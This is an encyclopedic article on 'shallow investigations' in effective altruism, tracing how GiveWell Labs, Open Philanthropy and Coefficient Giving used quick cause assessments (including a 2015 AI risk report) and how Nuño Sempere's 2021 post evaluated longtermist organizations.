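# Shallow investigations and shallow evaluations in effective altruism

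## What "shallow" means in effective altruism

In effective altruism, a shallow investigation is a quick, rough assessment that helps a funder or researcher decide what deserves closer study. It usually has a fixed time limit. The charity evaluator GiveWell began publishing these assessments in 2013, when its staff wanted to survey many possible areas for giving before funding any of them. Other groups have since adopted the word "shallow" for their own assessments.

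Effective altruism is a movement and field of research whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then try to do it. The Daily Herald traced its roots to a 1972 article in which the philosopher Peter Singer compared ignoring distant poverty to walking past a drowning child. The name came later. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, people around the groups Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours voted on December 5, 2011 to call their umbrella organization the Centre for Effective Altruism, with no plan to name a movement.

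Effective altruists compare problems that most donors never compare, such as malaria and factory farming. When GiveWell's staff asked around about which areas to enter, the most common advice was instead to "choose what you're passionate about" (GiveWell, 2013). Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so they take a special interest in catastrophes that could end civilization or permanently cripple it.

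### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. On September 8, 2011, they opened a more experimental branch, GiveWell Labs. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) complained that GiveWell had constrained its research by declaring its focus areas in advance. In June 2012, the research gained a donor with a fortune to give away, when GiveWell announced a close partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana.

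GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project on August 20, 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both open to many possible focus areas and open about the work itself. At first the project was only a brand, and its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and later dropped "Project" from its name. On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving because it wanted a name that other donors would not treat as synonymous with Good Ventures. By then it had directed more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

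Outsiders can read the shallow investigations only because of the early openness. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), staff once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that "didn't scale well."

### From charities to causes

*Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes GiveWell's first method, which it used from 2007 to 2011. GiveWell compared existing charities, looking for ones it could support without conditions and wanting empirical evidence that a donation would change lives at a high rate per dollar. It found some good charities but then ran out of them, because strong, general evidence existed for only a small set of programs, concentrated in global health and nutrition, and few charities specialized in those. GiveWell had also expected charities to bring their own plans,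 but they kept asking what agenda it wanted to fund.

In 2012, GiveWell staff studied nutrition, immunization, bednets and deworming, but none of that work changed a recommendation. The only change to GiveWell's list came from the emergence of a new group, GiveDirectly. In *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) took this as a sign of diminishing returns and planned to give GiveWell Labs more research time than the traditional work.

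GiveWell Labs first looked for projects, since a donor may want to fund one research group without funding the whole university. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, May 30, 2013) shifted the focus from projects to "causes." It defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people and organizations involved are likely to interact, and where evaluating many of them requires knowledge of overlapping subjects. Malaria is a cause in this sense, because someone who knows the field can judge another malaria project more easily, but that knowledge helps little in judging a project on open access to scientific papers.

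The change came mostly from frustrated attempts to judge projects one at a time. GiveWell already knew the work of the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, yet staff needed a small survey of the field's funders to get even a basic sense of Cochrane's situation. In unfamiliar areas, staff found their assessments "highly volatile", tending to change quickly with new information. Karnofsky added that good projects may not exist until a funder commits to a cause for several years and looks for them, and that nearly every major foundation already organizes its giving around causes.

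The point about volatility rests on staff experience, not a tally of cases, and the same problem may affect shallow investigations. If opinions about an unfamiliar project swing with each new fact, opinions about an unfamiliar cause may do the same after a couple of phone calls. GiveWell's *Research Meeting* notes of May 30, 2013, the same day as the post, record a similar worry about an even briefer "super shallow" look: it might lead to arbitrary decisions that staff would then hold with more certainty than if they had done no research. Their partial answer was to take great care in choosing which experts to call.

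GiveWell went ahead with shallow investigations because its list of causes was long. Its *Research Meeting* notes of May 23, 2013 put the list at about 100 causes. Alexander Berger, who led the work, had by then studied one field closely. GiveWell's *Research meeting* notes of May 9, 2013 gave a rule of thumb based on his experience, which was that it takes about 20 hours to get a sense of an area and about three months to learn what a funder could do there. One researcher would need 25 years to cover 100 causes at three months each, but only about one year at 20 hours each.

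### What the label means

GiveWell put a standard notice at the top of its shallow pages. In the version on its asteroid page, GiveWell (2013) says that "we typically work for a fixed amount of time" rather than continuing until every question has its best possible answer. The page has therefore had less research and vetting than a standard recommendation. GiveWell uses these overviews to decide how to prioritize further research, so they should not be read as advice on where to give.

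The time limit was the loosest part of the definition. Some of the first investigations took about 20 hours, but the literature on climate change required far more. A later, shorter notice on Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) describes "a brief look at an area" and gives the same purpose but no fixed time.

In the notice, GiveWell also asks readers to send in what its staff missed, and some did. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the page on nuclear security omitted the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That nonprofit spent $14 million in 2012, when foundations gave the field a total of about $31 million a year.

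There are two deeper levels of investigation. In a medium-depth investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, staff have many more conversations with experts and review the academic literature extensively. In a deep investigation, the funder commits staff or grants to a cause to learn about it.

"Shallow" describes how much work went into an investigation, not how important the topic is. GiveWell's website lists artificial intelligence, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy under "Shallow," along with broadband policy and software patent reform. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) concerns a war that could have "a catastrophic global impact," but carries a standard notice describing the investigation as "rather cursory." GiveWell spoke with three people and read the documents they shared. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) discusses human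 extinction and carries the same notice. In this case the notice understates the work, because it says GiveWell had "not previously examined" the topic, while the page reports several years of informal discussion, a good deal of reading, attendance at a conference and a search for opposing arguments.

Many writers in effective altruism open a post with an "epistemic status," a short note on how sure they are and how they did the work. For example, a writer might say that a post is based on two days of reading and that she is moderately confident in its conclusion. GiveWell's notice partly serves this purpose, but it is the same on every page, so it describes the usual process and not the strength of any particular claim. The line in *Nuclear security* about three interviews is closer to an epistemic status.

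### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A shallow investigation covers what the problem is, what a funder could do about it, and who else is working on it. The answers help a funder compare causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others, especially major philanthropists, are doing about it. Tractability is how much a funder could achieve. The list grew over time. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) named only "potential impact" and underinvestment by other philanthropists.

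Asteroids make a simple example, because scientists can count them.

- **Importance.** NASA reported that it had found all the near-Earth asteroids as large as the one believed to have killed the dinosaurs, and about 93% of those wider than one kilometer. The National Research Council put the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year, averaged over long stretches in which nothing happens.
- **Neglectedness.** Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of asteroids wider than 140 meters. Reaching that goal by 2030 would take $50 million a year, and NASA was spending about $20 million. The problem was short of money but not forgotten.
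- **Tractability.** The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, hoped to launch a space telescope for $450 million that would catalog 90% of the asteroids in that range.

GiveWell did not combine these figures into a score, but they allow a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness. Even if the telescope prevented all 91 expected deaths every year for fifty years, each death averted would cost about $100,000. A clear and workable plan is not enough to make a cause worth funding if earlier work has already removed most of the danger.

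A longtermist would object that the figure of 91 leaves out everyone who would never live if an impact ended civilization. The objection is fair, but it changes less here than one might expect because NASA had already accounted for the largest asteroids. The choice of intervention could matter more. GiveWell mentioned that a donor might lobby governments to pay for the telescope, but left the cost and the odds of success for later. Nine years later, Tan (2022), in *Shallow Report on Asteroids*, evaluated this kind of lobbying for the research group CEARCH and estimated that it was about twice as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity. He had expected an extremely low figure. Tan's estimate is also a quick one, but it illustrates how much a verdict on a cause can depend on which intervention the investigator evaluates.

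Some of the criteria are easier than others to apply in a few hours. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (jefftk, 2013) transcribes an August 2013 phone call in which Karnofsky discussed GiveWell's method with Shulman and three others. One participant urged GiveWell to study how its causes would affect the world in 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important but doubted that an hour spent on them would yield anything he trusted. He preferred to ask how crowded a field was, which he called "a very answerable question." He thought a shallow look took him from the knowledge of someone who had read a magazine article to that of someone who had talked to a couple of experts, and that this would improve later work on long-run effects.

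Crowdedness is only a rough guide, however. Commenting on a September 2013 update from GiveWell (2013), a reader named Uri Katz asked whether the money in a well-funded cause might be badly spent, leaving its best organizations overlooked. Alexander, who signed the reply, conceded that an outsider can quickly learn how much others spend but not how well they spend it, and that GiveWell would probably miss some good opportunities as a result.

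### Where the word came from

The earliest securely dated use appears to be in GiveWell's *Research Meeting* notes of April 24, 2013, where Berger reports on "a shallow investigation of the impacts of climate change." The asteroid page is dated March 2013, but GiveWell may have added its notice later. The term was evidently still internal in April. *GiveWell Labs Update* (Karnofsky, 2013), published on the day of that meeting, describes a plan to investigate many causes "at very low depth" without using the word "shallow." By May 30 the term had appeared on the blog, in quotation marks, and staff were already using "the shallows" among themselves.

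The noun that follows "shallow" varies. GiveWell used both "shallow investigation" and "shallow overview" for the same thing, and Giving What We Can's *Moving people rather than money* called one of the results a "'shallow' review." Katja Grace, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "shallow" itself as a noun when she published a set of interviews as part of a "Cause Prioritization Shallow." The Happier Lives Institute titled its 2023 reports on pain relief, immigration reform and lead exposure "shallow cause explorations." All of these look at causes or broad problems. Nuño Sempere's 2021 post, which has "shallow evaluations" in its title, looks at organizations, and a quick judgment of an organization is also a judgment of the people who work there.

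## How Open Philanthropy used shallow investigations to choose causes

Open Philanthropy chose its causes in stages, spending more time at each stage on fewer causes. The method dates from its years as GiveWell Labs, and Coefficient Giving still uses a version of it.

### From a long list to a program officer

According to Coefficient Giving, staff kept a long internal list of causes drawn from conversations, reading and the work of other foundations. If a cause looked likely to do well on importance, neglectedness and tractability, someone did a shallow investigation by speaking with a few experts and reading background material. In May 2013, Karnofsky planned for each investigation to take about 20 hours, but Berger, who was also leading the deeper work, hoped to finish only about one report a month. At that pace, covering 100 causes would take more than eight years.

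The most promising causes went on to a medium-depth investigation of about three months. Staff sometimes made small grants at this stage to see what there was to fund. They ended with a tentative view on whether the cause offered enough good grants to justify searching for a program officer, a specialist who works full-time on one cause. Karnofsky wanted contractors, such as subject experts or consulting firms, to do the medium-depth work. But Karnofsky (2013) reported in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* that GiveWell had found no suitable ones, so its own staff were doing all of it, slowly.

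A program officer would have been the natural person to lead a deep investigation, but GiveWell had nobody it was ready to hire and could not spare a generalist. In *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, Karnofsky (2013) listed substitutes. GiveWell could pay a possible program officer as a consultant, as a trial hire. It could pay several experts to draft a strategy together, or give around $100,000 to a small organization or an academic and see what resulted. GiveWell would vet these grants less than a normal recommendation because it was making them partly to learn. Karnofsky expected to learn little from many of them and reserved the right to stop following up on them.

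Fifty such projects in a year would cost $5 million, which he estimated was a fraction of a percent of what Good Ventures would give over its lifetime. GiveWell was short of staff but not money, so it made sense to spend $100,000 to save an analyst's time. It would make more sense for a small donor to use their own time to save money.

### Deciding what to find out

In shallow and medium-depth investigations, staff looked for the information most likely to change their views per hour spent gathering it. By this rule, they would call a foundation officer before trying to estimate the chance of nuclear war. The call takes an hour and may reveal that other donors already give a field tens of millions of dollars a year. A good estimate could matter more, but it might take months and still leave the investigator unsure.

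Karnofsky accepted that such an investigation would leave some important questions unanswered. The aim was only to make the choice of causes better informed. The rule also depends on guesswork, since nobody knows how surprising an answer will be before hearing it.

### How practice departed from the plan

Staff spent more than the 20-hour limit on climate change. They also did investigations of several depths at once, because they thought experience with deep investigations might change how they did shallow ones.

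GiveWell considered both how promising a cause was and how ready it was to investigate it. Karnofsky explained that GiveWell picked meta-research, the study of how research is done, for its first medium-depth investigation partly because staff already knew the subject. He expected readiness to matter less over time, but in September 2013 GiveWell was still favoring causes for which it had a workable plan and suitable people. Karnofsky described much of the goal as "learning how to learn."

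By then GiveWell had published ten shallow reports and one medium-depth report, on open science. Two more medium-depth reports, on geoengineering and criminal justice reform, were nearly finished. Karnofsky named seven candidates for deep work: those three causes, plus labor mobility, factory farming, malaria control and the history of philanthropy. GiveWell had never done a formal shallow or medium-depth investigation of malaria control, but it knew the field from its research on the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bednets, and had noticed gaps in areas such as research on insecticide resistance. Karnofsky was not confident that the same seven causes would look best a year later.

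A high place on the list did not guarantee funding either. For 2014, Open Philanthropy planned to make lasting commitments to a few causes, with $5 million to $30 million a year available for each. *Open Philanthropy Project Update: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) described a looser approach of keeping a longer list of priorities and waiting for a strong grant opportunity or job candidate. Within six months, Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to at least one "big bet," meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million.

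### Why the method failed in science

Open Philanthropy planned to choose areas of science in the same way. In mid-2015, staff listed about 40 areas related to biology and picked about 15 for special attention, using rough estimates of the size of each problem, funding data and their intuitions about neglect. By September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that staff had found no effective way to do shallow investigations in science. Every field required a lot of work from both generalists and scientific advisers.

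The advisers eventually settled on spending about a month on each field. They studied five research goals this way, including the mechanisms of aging, obesity and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Beckstead (2017), in *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research*, judged that this gave them a useful overview of the technical problems. It was less useful for answering the questions a funder needs answered to judge tractability and neglectedness: which advances were realistic and how soon, how much money a field could absorb, and how much of the best work would happen anyway.

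The list of favorites also changed little. The first guesses may have been right, but Beckstead did not think the investigations were a good enough basis for choosing focus areas and hiring people to lead them. He could not think of a version that would be good enough without taking too much time.

The work did turn up some excellent individual grants. One went to Target Malaria, a research project. Beckstead put its expected cost per life saved at perhaps 5 to 20 times lower than the Against Malaria Foundation's roughly $7,500, or about $375 to $1,500, although he called the estimate less robust. Open Philanthropy therefore dropped its plan to choose a few areas first and instead let its scientific advisers look for outstanding grants across about a dozen. Beckstead was pleased with the grants but unsure whether hiring specialists in a couple of areas would have worked better.

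### The 2015 report on AI risk

GiveWell's staff had been discussing AI risk with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2011. They also had two scientific advisers on the subject: Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2014, staff spoke with three senior computer scientists, partly to learn why the field had paid so little attention to the arguments about risk. GiveWell still labeled its 2015 report a shallow investigation and organized it around the usual three questions.

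**What is the problem?** GiveWell thought it plausible that AI systems would be able to do many or all human cognitive tasks within the century. People might lose control of a powerful system pursuing a badly specified goal, a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*. Governments or other groups might also use AI as a weapon or for social control. GiveWell thought misuse might be as important as loss of control, although the main organizations in the field had studied it less.

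**What are possible interventions?** A donor could fund technical research on making AI systems robust, predictable and aligned with human goals. A donor could also support work on law, ethics, economics and policy, or education in any of these subjects.

**Who else is working on it?** Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, to distribute to researchers. Researchers sent the institute about 300 applications, asking for nearly $100 million in total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had an annual budget of about $1 million.

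GiveWell acknowledged that it could not tell when human-level AI might arrive, or how quickly AI might then go from subhuman to superhuman ability. Chess programs had taken decades to go from matching strong players to beating every human. Loss of control also seemed to require a system that acted as an agent across many domains, and narrower tools might change the world first. GiveWell guessed that the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away, in which case later research might make early efforts redundant. It concluded that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausible risks and very high stakes, was a reason to prepare.

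That argument is weaker than it looks, because many speculative dangers are plausible, uncertain and enormous. GiveWell's case also needed evidence that a donor could do something useful, and here it relied mostly on the judgment of its two advisers and on researchers' interest in the new grants. Its list of questions for further study covered much of what was missing:

- How soon might advanced AI arrive, and what specific risks might it bring?
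- Which technical research matters most, and who should do it?
- What could policy research or advocacy do about misuse?
- Could a donor build up the field by funding doctoral students and fellowships?
- Could methods of funding from nuclear weapons policy or other fields work for AI?
- How large is the risk of misuse compared with the risk of losing control?

Open Philanthropy's *Research Reports* dates the report August 11, 2015, five months after the organization added AI to its priorities. In March, it had placed biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment" but did not know how much room Musk's gift had left for other donors.

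A conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January strongly influenced the March decision. Staff had paused their own investigation when they heard about the conference. Afterward, a wide range of experts signed an open letter supporting research on making AI beneficial, and Open Philanthropy took this as strong evidence that its concerns were reasonable.

Funding also came before the report. Around May, staff told the Future of Life Institute that they planned to recommend at least $1 million, and the final grant was $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). In *Key Writings on AI Development from Open Philanthropy Staff* (2024), Open Philanthropy described the report as its "first brief look" at AI risk, taken while it was deciding whether to prioritize the issue. The dates do not fit that description well. Staff were publishing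 many reports long after doing the research, so the work behind this one may have influenced the decision, but the published page mostly explained a decision Open Philanthropy had already made.

In April 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for the year. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned Daniel Dewey to it full-time and committed much of his own time and Beckstead's. He expected this to slow the search for other causes. He set a goal of at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but no such goal for AI because few projects were ready for funding.

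The following month, Karnofsky returned to two questions the report had left open. He now saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, within 20 years. Talks with specialists had also persuaded him that useful technical research could be done right away. These two changes reduced his biggest reservation, which had been about tractability.

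He also looked for critics. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, spoke with 25, and found fewer strong skeptics than it expected. This is modest evidence, since a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be skeptical declined to talk. Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber."

By September 2016, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to the cause, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. This was more than six times the grant to the Future of Life Institute a year earlier.

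### A comparison with nuclear weapons

Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* is another shallow report on a possible global catastrophe. Staff spoke with 12 people for it, including representatives of most of the large funders in the field.

Neglectedness was the clearest difference between the two causes. Foundations were still spending about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons policy, on top of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's budget of $17 million to $18 million. The two main institutes working on AI risk had a little over $2 million a year between them, plus whatever they could win from Musk's gift. Staff found the largest gap in nuclear policy was work outside the United States, but the people they interviewed advised against starting there because a new funder would struggle to choose and monitor grants abroad.

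Open Philanthropy left the probability of nuclear war for further investigation, which is consistent with the information-per-hour rule. Its comparison of nuclear war with AI therefore depended much more on money and available projects than on which catastrophe was more likely.

### How many causes advanced

GiveWell lists 26 different shallow reports under policy, global catastrophic risks and international development. Six correspond to a cause that Open Philanthropy later made a focus area or a leading priority. Open Philanthropy's website still listed four of the six as focus areas in 2025.

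| Subject of the shallow report | What followed | Focus area in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in industrial agriculture | A program officer from 2015 | Yes |
| Biosecurity | A program officer from 2016 | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | A program officer and senior staff time from 2016 | Yes |
| U.S. foreign aid | Low priority in 2015, a focus area later | Yes, as global aid policy |
| International labor mobility | A leading priority in 2015, as immigration policy | No |
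| Land use reform | A leading priority in 2015 | Not under that name |

The rate is between 15% and 23%, depending on whether the last two count. The AI report came out after the decision, so the rate does not measure how often a shallow report caused a commitment. Not every focus area started with one of these reports. Criminal justice reform, which got a program officer in 2015, is not among the 26. Open Philanthropy chose it for its first medium-depth investigation in policy because it saw a political window of opportunity.

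The published reports also cover only a small sample of the causes investigated. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) says the organization has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, so the share that became focus areas must be much lower than the published list suggests.

### The process in 2025 and 2026

The stages remain, but a successful cause now gets a fund with its own leader. Coefficient Giving now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict over several years. Lead poisoning is one cause that became a higher priority. In 2015, GiveWell thought it might look at a couple of grants for reducing lead in soil. In 2024, Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which gave out $42 million in its first year.

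Most of the published shallow reports date from 2013 to 2016, but new ones still appear. Recent reports cover health problems. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Hepatitis Delta* estimates that the disease causes the loss of about 3.5 million years of healthy life each year. A Cause Prioritization team does this work for the global health and wellbeing portfolio. Coefficient Giving recently advertised for staff to join that team and help launch new funds of more than $100 million each.

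The reports have become much more quantitative. Coefficient Giving's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), a shallow investigation of infections that no longer respond to drugs, starts with two estimates of the yearly harm. If every resistant infection became treatable, the world would save 14 million years of healthy life. If the infections never happened at all, it would save 66 million. Most interventions would achieve something in between, so the investigator added 30% of the difference to the lower figure:

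14 million + 0.30 × (66 million − 14 million) ≈ 30 million

Coefficient Giving values a year of healthy life at $100,000, which makes the problem worth about $3 trillion. The investigator called the 30% a ballpark figure, and the total could be anywhere from 14 million to 66 million years depending on the percentage chosen. The report lists about 50 possible interventions, with rough cost-effectiveness estimates for some. In 2013, Karnofsky thought that getting a strong sense of the specific giving opportunities would take much more time than a shallow investigation allowed.

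## Shallow evaluations of organizations and research fields

After choosing a cause, a donor still has to choose among the organizations working on it. In global health, GiveWell estimates how much good a charity does per dollar and recommends the best ones. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) tested whether a similar quantitative approach would work in longtermism. He posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 24, 2021, while working at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small group that studies forecasting and estimation.

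Sempere evaluated nine organizations in the main text. He put three more in an appendix because he was less sure of his evaluations of them.

| Organization | What it did | Sempere's tentative view |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Studied how to feed people after a catastrophe | Good case for the work, doubts about how well ALLFED did it |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Promoted longtermist policy in the UK Parliament | Very cheap and promising |
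| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Academic research on threats to humanity | Too few researchers on valuable topics |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | Probably valuable |
| Future of Life Institute | Conferences, policy campaigns and grants | Uncertain |
| LessWrong | Online forum on rationality and AI | A lot of research for a small staff |
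| Rethink Priorities | Research group | Too few longtermist staff to judge |
| Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance | New policy organization | Worth funding for its first two years |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | Valuable, but unsure about expansion |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (appendix) | Research on preventing extreme suffering | Little enthusiasm for its agenda, unsure of its impact |
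| Future of Humanity Institute (appendix) | Research institute at Oxford | High opinion, based largely on its status |
| Global Priorities Institute (appendix) | Philosophy and economics of doing good | Unclear path to impact |

To keep the project manageable, he left out most of the organizations that a blogger called Larks already covered in a yearly comparison of AI safety charities. He also skipped "meta" organizations, such as funds that give to other groups. A footnote lists 14 omissions, including QURI itself, which he planned to evaluate later, and the Center for Election Science, which he left out partly for lack of time and partly because its path to impact was much clearer than the others'.

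Each evaluation starts with an epistemic status, followed by questions and tentative answers. These statuses vary much more than GiveWell's standard notice. For example, Sempere was "very sure" that the parliamentary group was inexpensive. But he wrote that his section on the Future of Humanity Institute arguably shouldn't exist, because the institute was too large to evaluate quickly. He also made 27 numerical predictions on Foretold, a forecasting platform. They were only his own guesses, but anyone can check a prediction later, which is harder to do with an impression that an organization is competent.

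### Why there was no ranking

Sempere had expected to produce GiveWell-style estimates that were "many, many orders of magnitude more uncertain." Wide ranges alone would not have prevented him from ranking organizations. He imagined one organization producing between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value from some amount of resources, and another between 0.01 and 1,000. The first is still the better choice, even though the ranges overlap. If each range is a 90% interval and the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first organization produces more value about 85% of the time.

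But he could not find a good unit. Counting research projects and adjusting for quality would treat a good paper on emergency food like an equally good paper on moral philosophy, although the two could have very different effects. He also mentioned the "microtopia," one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future. That unit could cover any organization, but someone would still have to work out how many microtopias a paper is worth. He would also have had to answer and quantify the open questions about each organization before converting anything.

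The questions differed between organizations. Sempere wondered whether he should have used the same list for all of them, covering, for example, leadership and the importance of the problem. Michael Aird, a researcher who worked at two of the organizations, defended the tailored questions because the organizations had different plans and ways to fail. Aird suggested grouping the questions under a few shared criteria, which would have made comparison easier.

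Longtermism makes the measurement problem worse, since its supporters often look for impact where it is hard to measure. 80,000 Hours tracked how many people changed their career plans, but thought these changes accounted for only a minority of its value. An evaluator could measure the career changes and scale up to estimate the total, but Sempere had found that this leads to large errors. If career changes make up between 10% and 40% of the value, the total could be 2.5 to 10 times the measured part.

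### The dispute over ALLFED

ALLFED had already published a model of its own impact, so Sempere could dispute specific numbers. The model compared spending on AI safety with spending on alternative foods, which people could produce after a nuclear war blocked the sun. It gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar for food did more good at the current margin, and about 60% confidence that this would still be true of the 100 millionth dollar. Using his own estimates, Sempere got about 50% for marginal money and 15% for $100 million, though he thought the 15% was too low.

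The gap made him distrust the 95% figure. He also thought the cause had passed a kind of stress test, because emergency food still came out about even with AI safety under his much more pessimistic inputs.

David Denkenberger, ALLFED's head, replied that Sempere had misunderstood the model. Sempere had doubted that anyone could affect 3% to 50% of humanity's future, but the range referred to the share of the damage from a nuclear war that preparation could prevent. Denkenberger gave an example with a 10% chance of war over 30 years, a war that would cost humanity 10% of its long-term potential, and preparation that would prevent half of that loss:

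0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

If the war happened, preparation would save 5% of humanity's potential, not 50%.

ALLFED and Sempere had also estimated the costs of different plans. ALLFED's $30 million to $200 million would pay for planning and research, and countries would convert paper factories to make food only after a catastrophe. Sempere's $50 million to $50 billion assumed that some factories would already be running. He replied that the cheaper plan might do 2 to 10 times less good than his version, because institutions ignore or forget plans.

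Sempere accepted that he had probably misread the damage figure. He raised the top of his own range from 5% to 15% in the spreadsheet but left the post unchanged, so the 50% in the post still comes from his earlier inputs. The correction favored ALLFED, though he said it changed his estimates only slightly.

He still found ALLFED's numbers too high. He argued that someone with $100 million in 1980 could hardly have made the COVID-19 pandemic 10% less bad. Denkenberger objected that governments had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, while ALLFED could find no preparations for feeding whole populations through several years of catastrophe. The first money spent on a problem usually does the most good, which is a good reason to expect more from ALLFED's early spending, but a plan still might not be usable decades later.

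There was much less evidence about ALLFED's competence. Some of Sempere's colleagues had the impression that its work was not very good, and he reported that ALLFED had not answered his questions about its budget and staff. Denkenberger could find no such inquiry. Sempere then said the mistake was most likely his, because he had confused two web addresses. The remaining evidence was the opinions of unnamed colleagues, which readers could not check.

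### Votes, grants and a list of researchers

Sempere used shortcuts for other organizations. For LessWrong, he assumed that 100 votes on posts represented two weeks of research. The forum's users cast about 40,000 votes in 2020, which gave 800 weeks, or about 17 researcher-years by his rounding. With about six staff members, LessWrong seemed to produce nearly three years of research for each year of staff time.

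Most of the research time came from the people who wrote the posts, some of whom had other employers. Employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written about a quarter of the most popular posts. Sempere said the main uncertainty was whether the writers would have published the same work elsewhere. A commenter, steve2152, offered his own case in LessWrong's favor. He had a full-time job and no obvious credentials when he started posting there in 2019, and by 2021 he was working full-time on AI safety.

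To evaluate CSET, Sempere read congressional testimony by its researchers. When Open Philanthropy made the grant that launched the think tank, it worried that drawing attention to AI might lead to premature regulation, but Sempere found the testimony careful. He could not tell whether it had influenced policy, so he relied on Open Philanthropy's decision to give $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. This was reasonable for someone with little knowledge of Washington, but it makes the evaluation nearly useless as a check on Open Philanthropy's judgment.

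His evaluation of CSER was the most personal. He skimmed its researchers' past work and sorted them into about 5 who were "aligned," about 4 he was unsure of, and about 14 who were "unaligned or unproductive." People who commented on the evaluation called it "almost unfairly subjective," and he included their criticism in the post. He gave the section's epistemic status as "unmitigated inside view," and later explained that he would normally average his impression with that of CSER's leaders, who probably knew more, but had not done so here. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, pointed out that the same seemed true of nearly every evaluation in the post.

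The quick verdict on CSER also counted against the parliamentary group. Sempere hesitated over the group because it was close to CSER, and said he would prefer it to take advice from the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Errors and corrections

When a reader asked how long the work had taken, Sempere guessed two weeks to a month, not full-time. He had not recorded his hours for each organization and said he should have. Even a month of full-time work would have allowed less than two working days per organization.

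He warned readers not to base real decisions on the evaluations as they stood, and gave his error counts for two similar posts. In a review of 24 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, he had made 2 significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. In an evaluation of 10 prize-winning forum posts, he had made significant errors in at least 3. At those rates, between one and four of the twelve organizations' evaluations would contain a significant error. Few evaluators publish any error rate, though these samples are small and the work was different each time.

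Readers soon corrected several details. Sempere had thought the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team was surprisingly small. David Manheim, a contractor for the team, explained that it also worked with fellows, doctoral students and staff at other organizations who did not appear on its website. Sempere had also called the Center on Long-Term Risk fairly disconnected from other longtermist groups, but Aird named several people who had worked both there and at other such groups.

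Such public comments are useful, but they are more likely to correct an evaluation that is too harsh than one that is too favorable. Ozzie Gooen, Sempere's colleague at QURI, noted that people who have had bad experiences with an organization may keep quiet to avoid giving offense.

### Who the evaluations were for

Aird asked Sempere what the post was for. It might help small donors, large donors or job seekers, put pressure on the organizations, or test whether this kind of evaluation was possible. Aird had noticed that Sempere rarely discussed whether an organization could use more money, which a donor would need to know.

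Sempere said he had mainly wanted to test the method, learn about the field and show what QURI could do. He did not aim to advise small donors, though he did not mind if they used the post, and he was happy for job seekers to read it. He hoped to inform further research for large donors. He thought it plausible that spending $5,000 to $10,000 on a better version could make a $50,000 donation more than 10% to 20% better, which would more than repay the cost of the research.

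Gooen was more interested in where talented people worked and how donors allocated much larger sums. He wanted other people to eventually do most of the evaluating, preferably from outside the large organizations so that they would be less biased.

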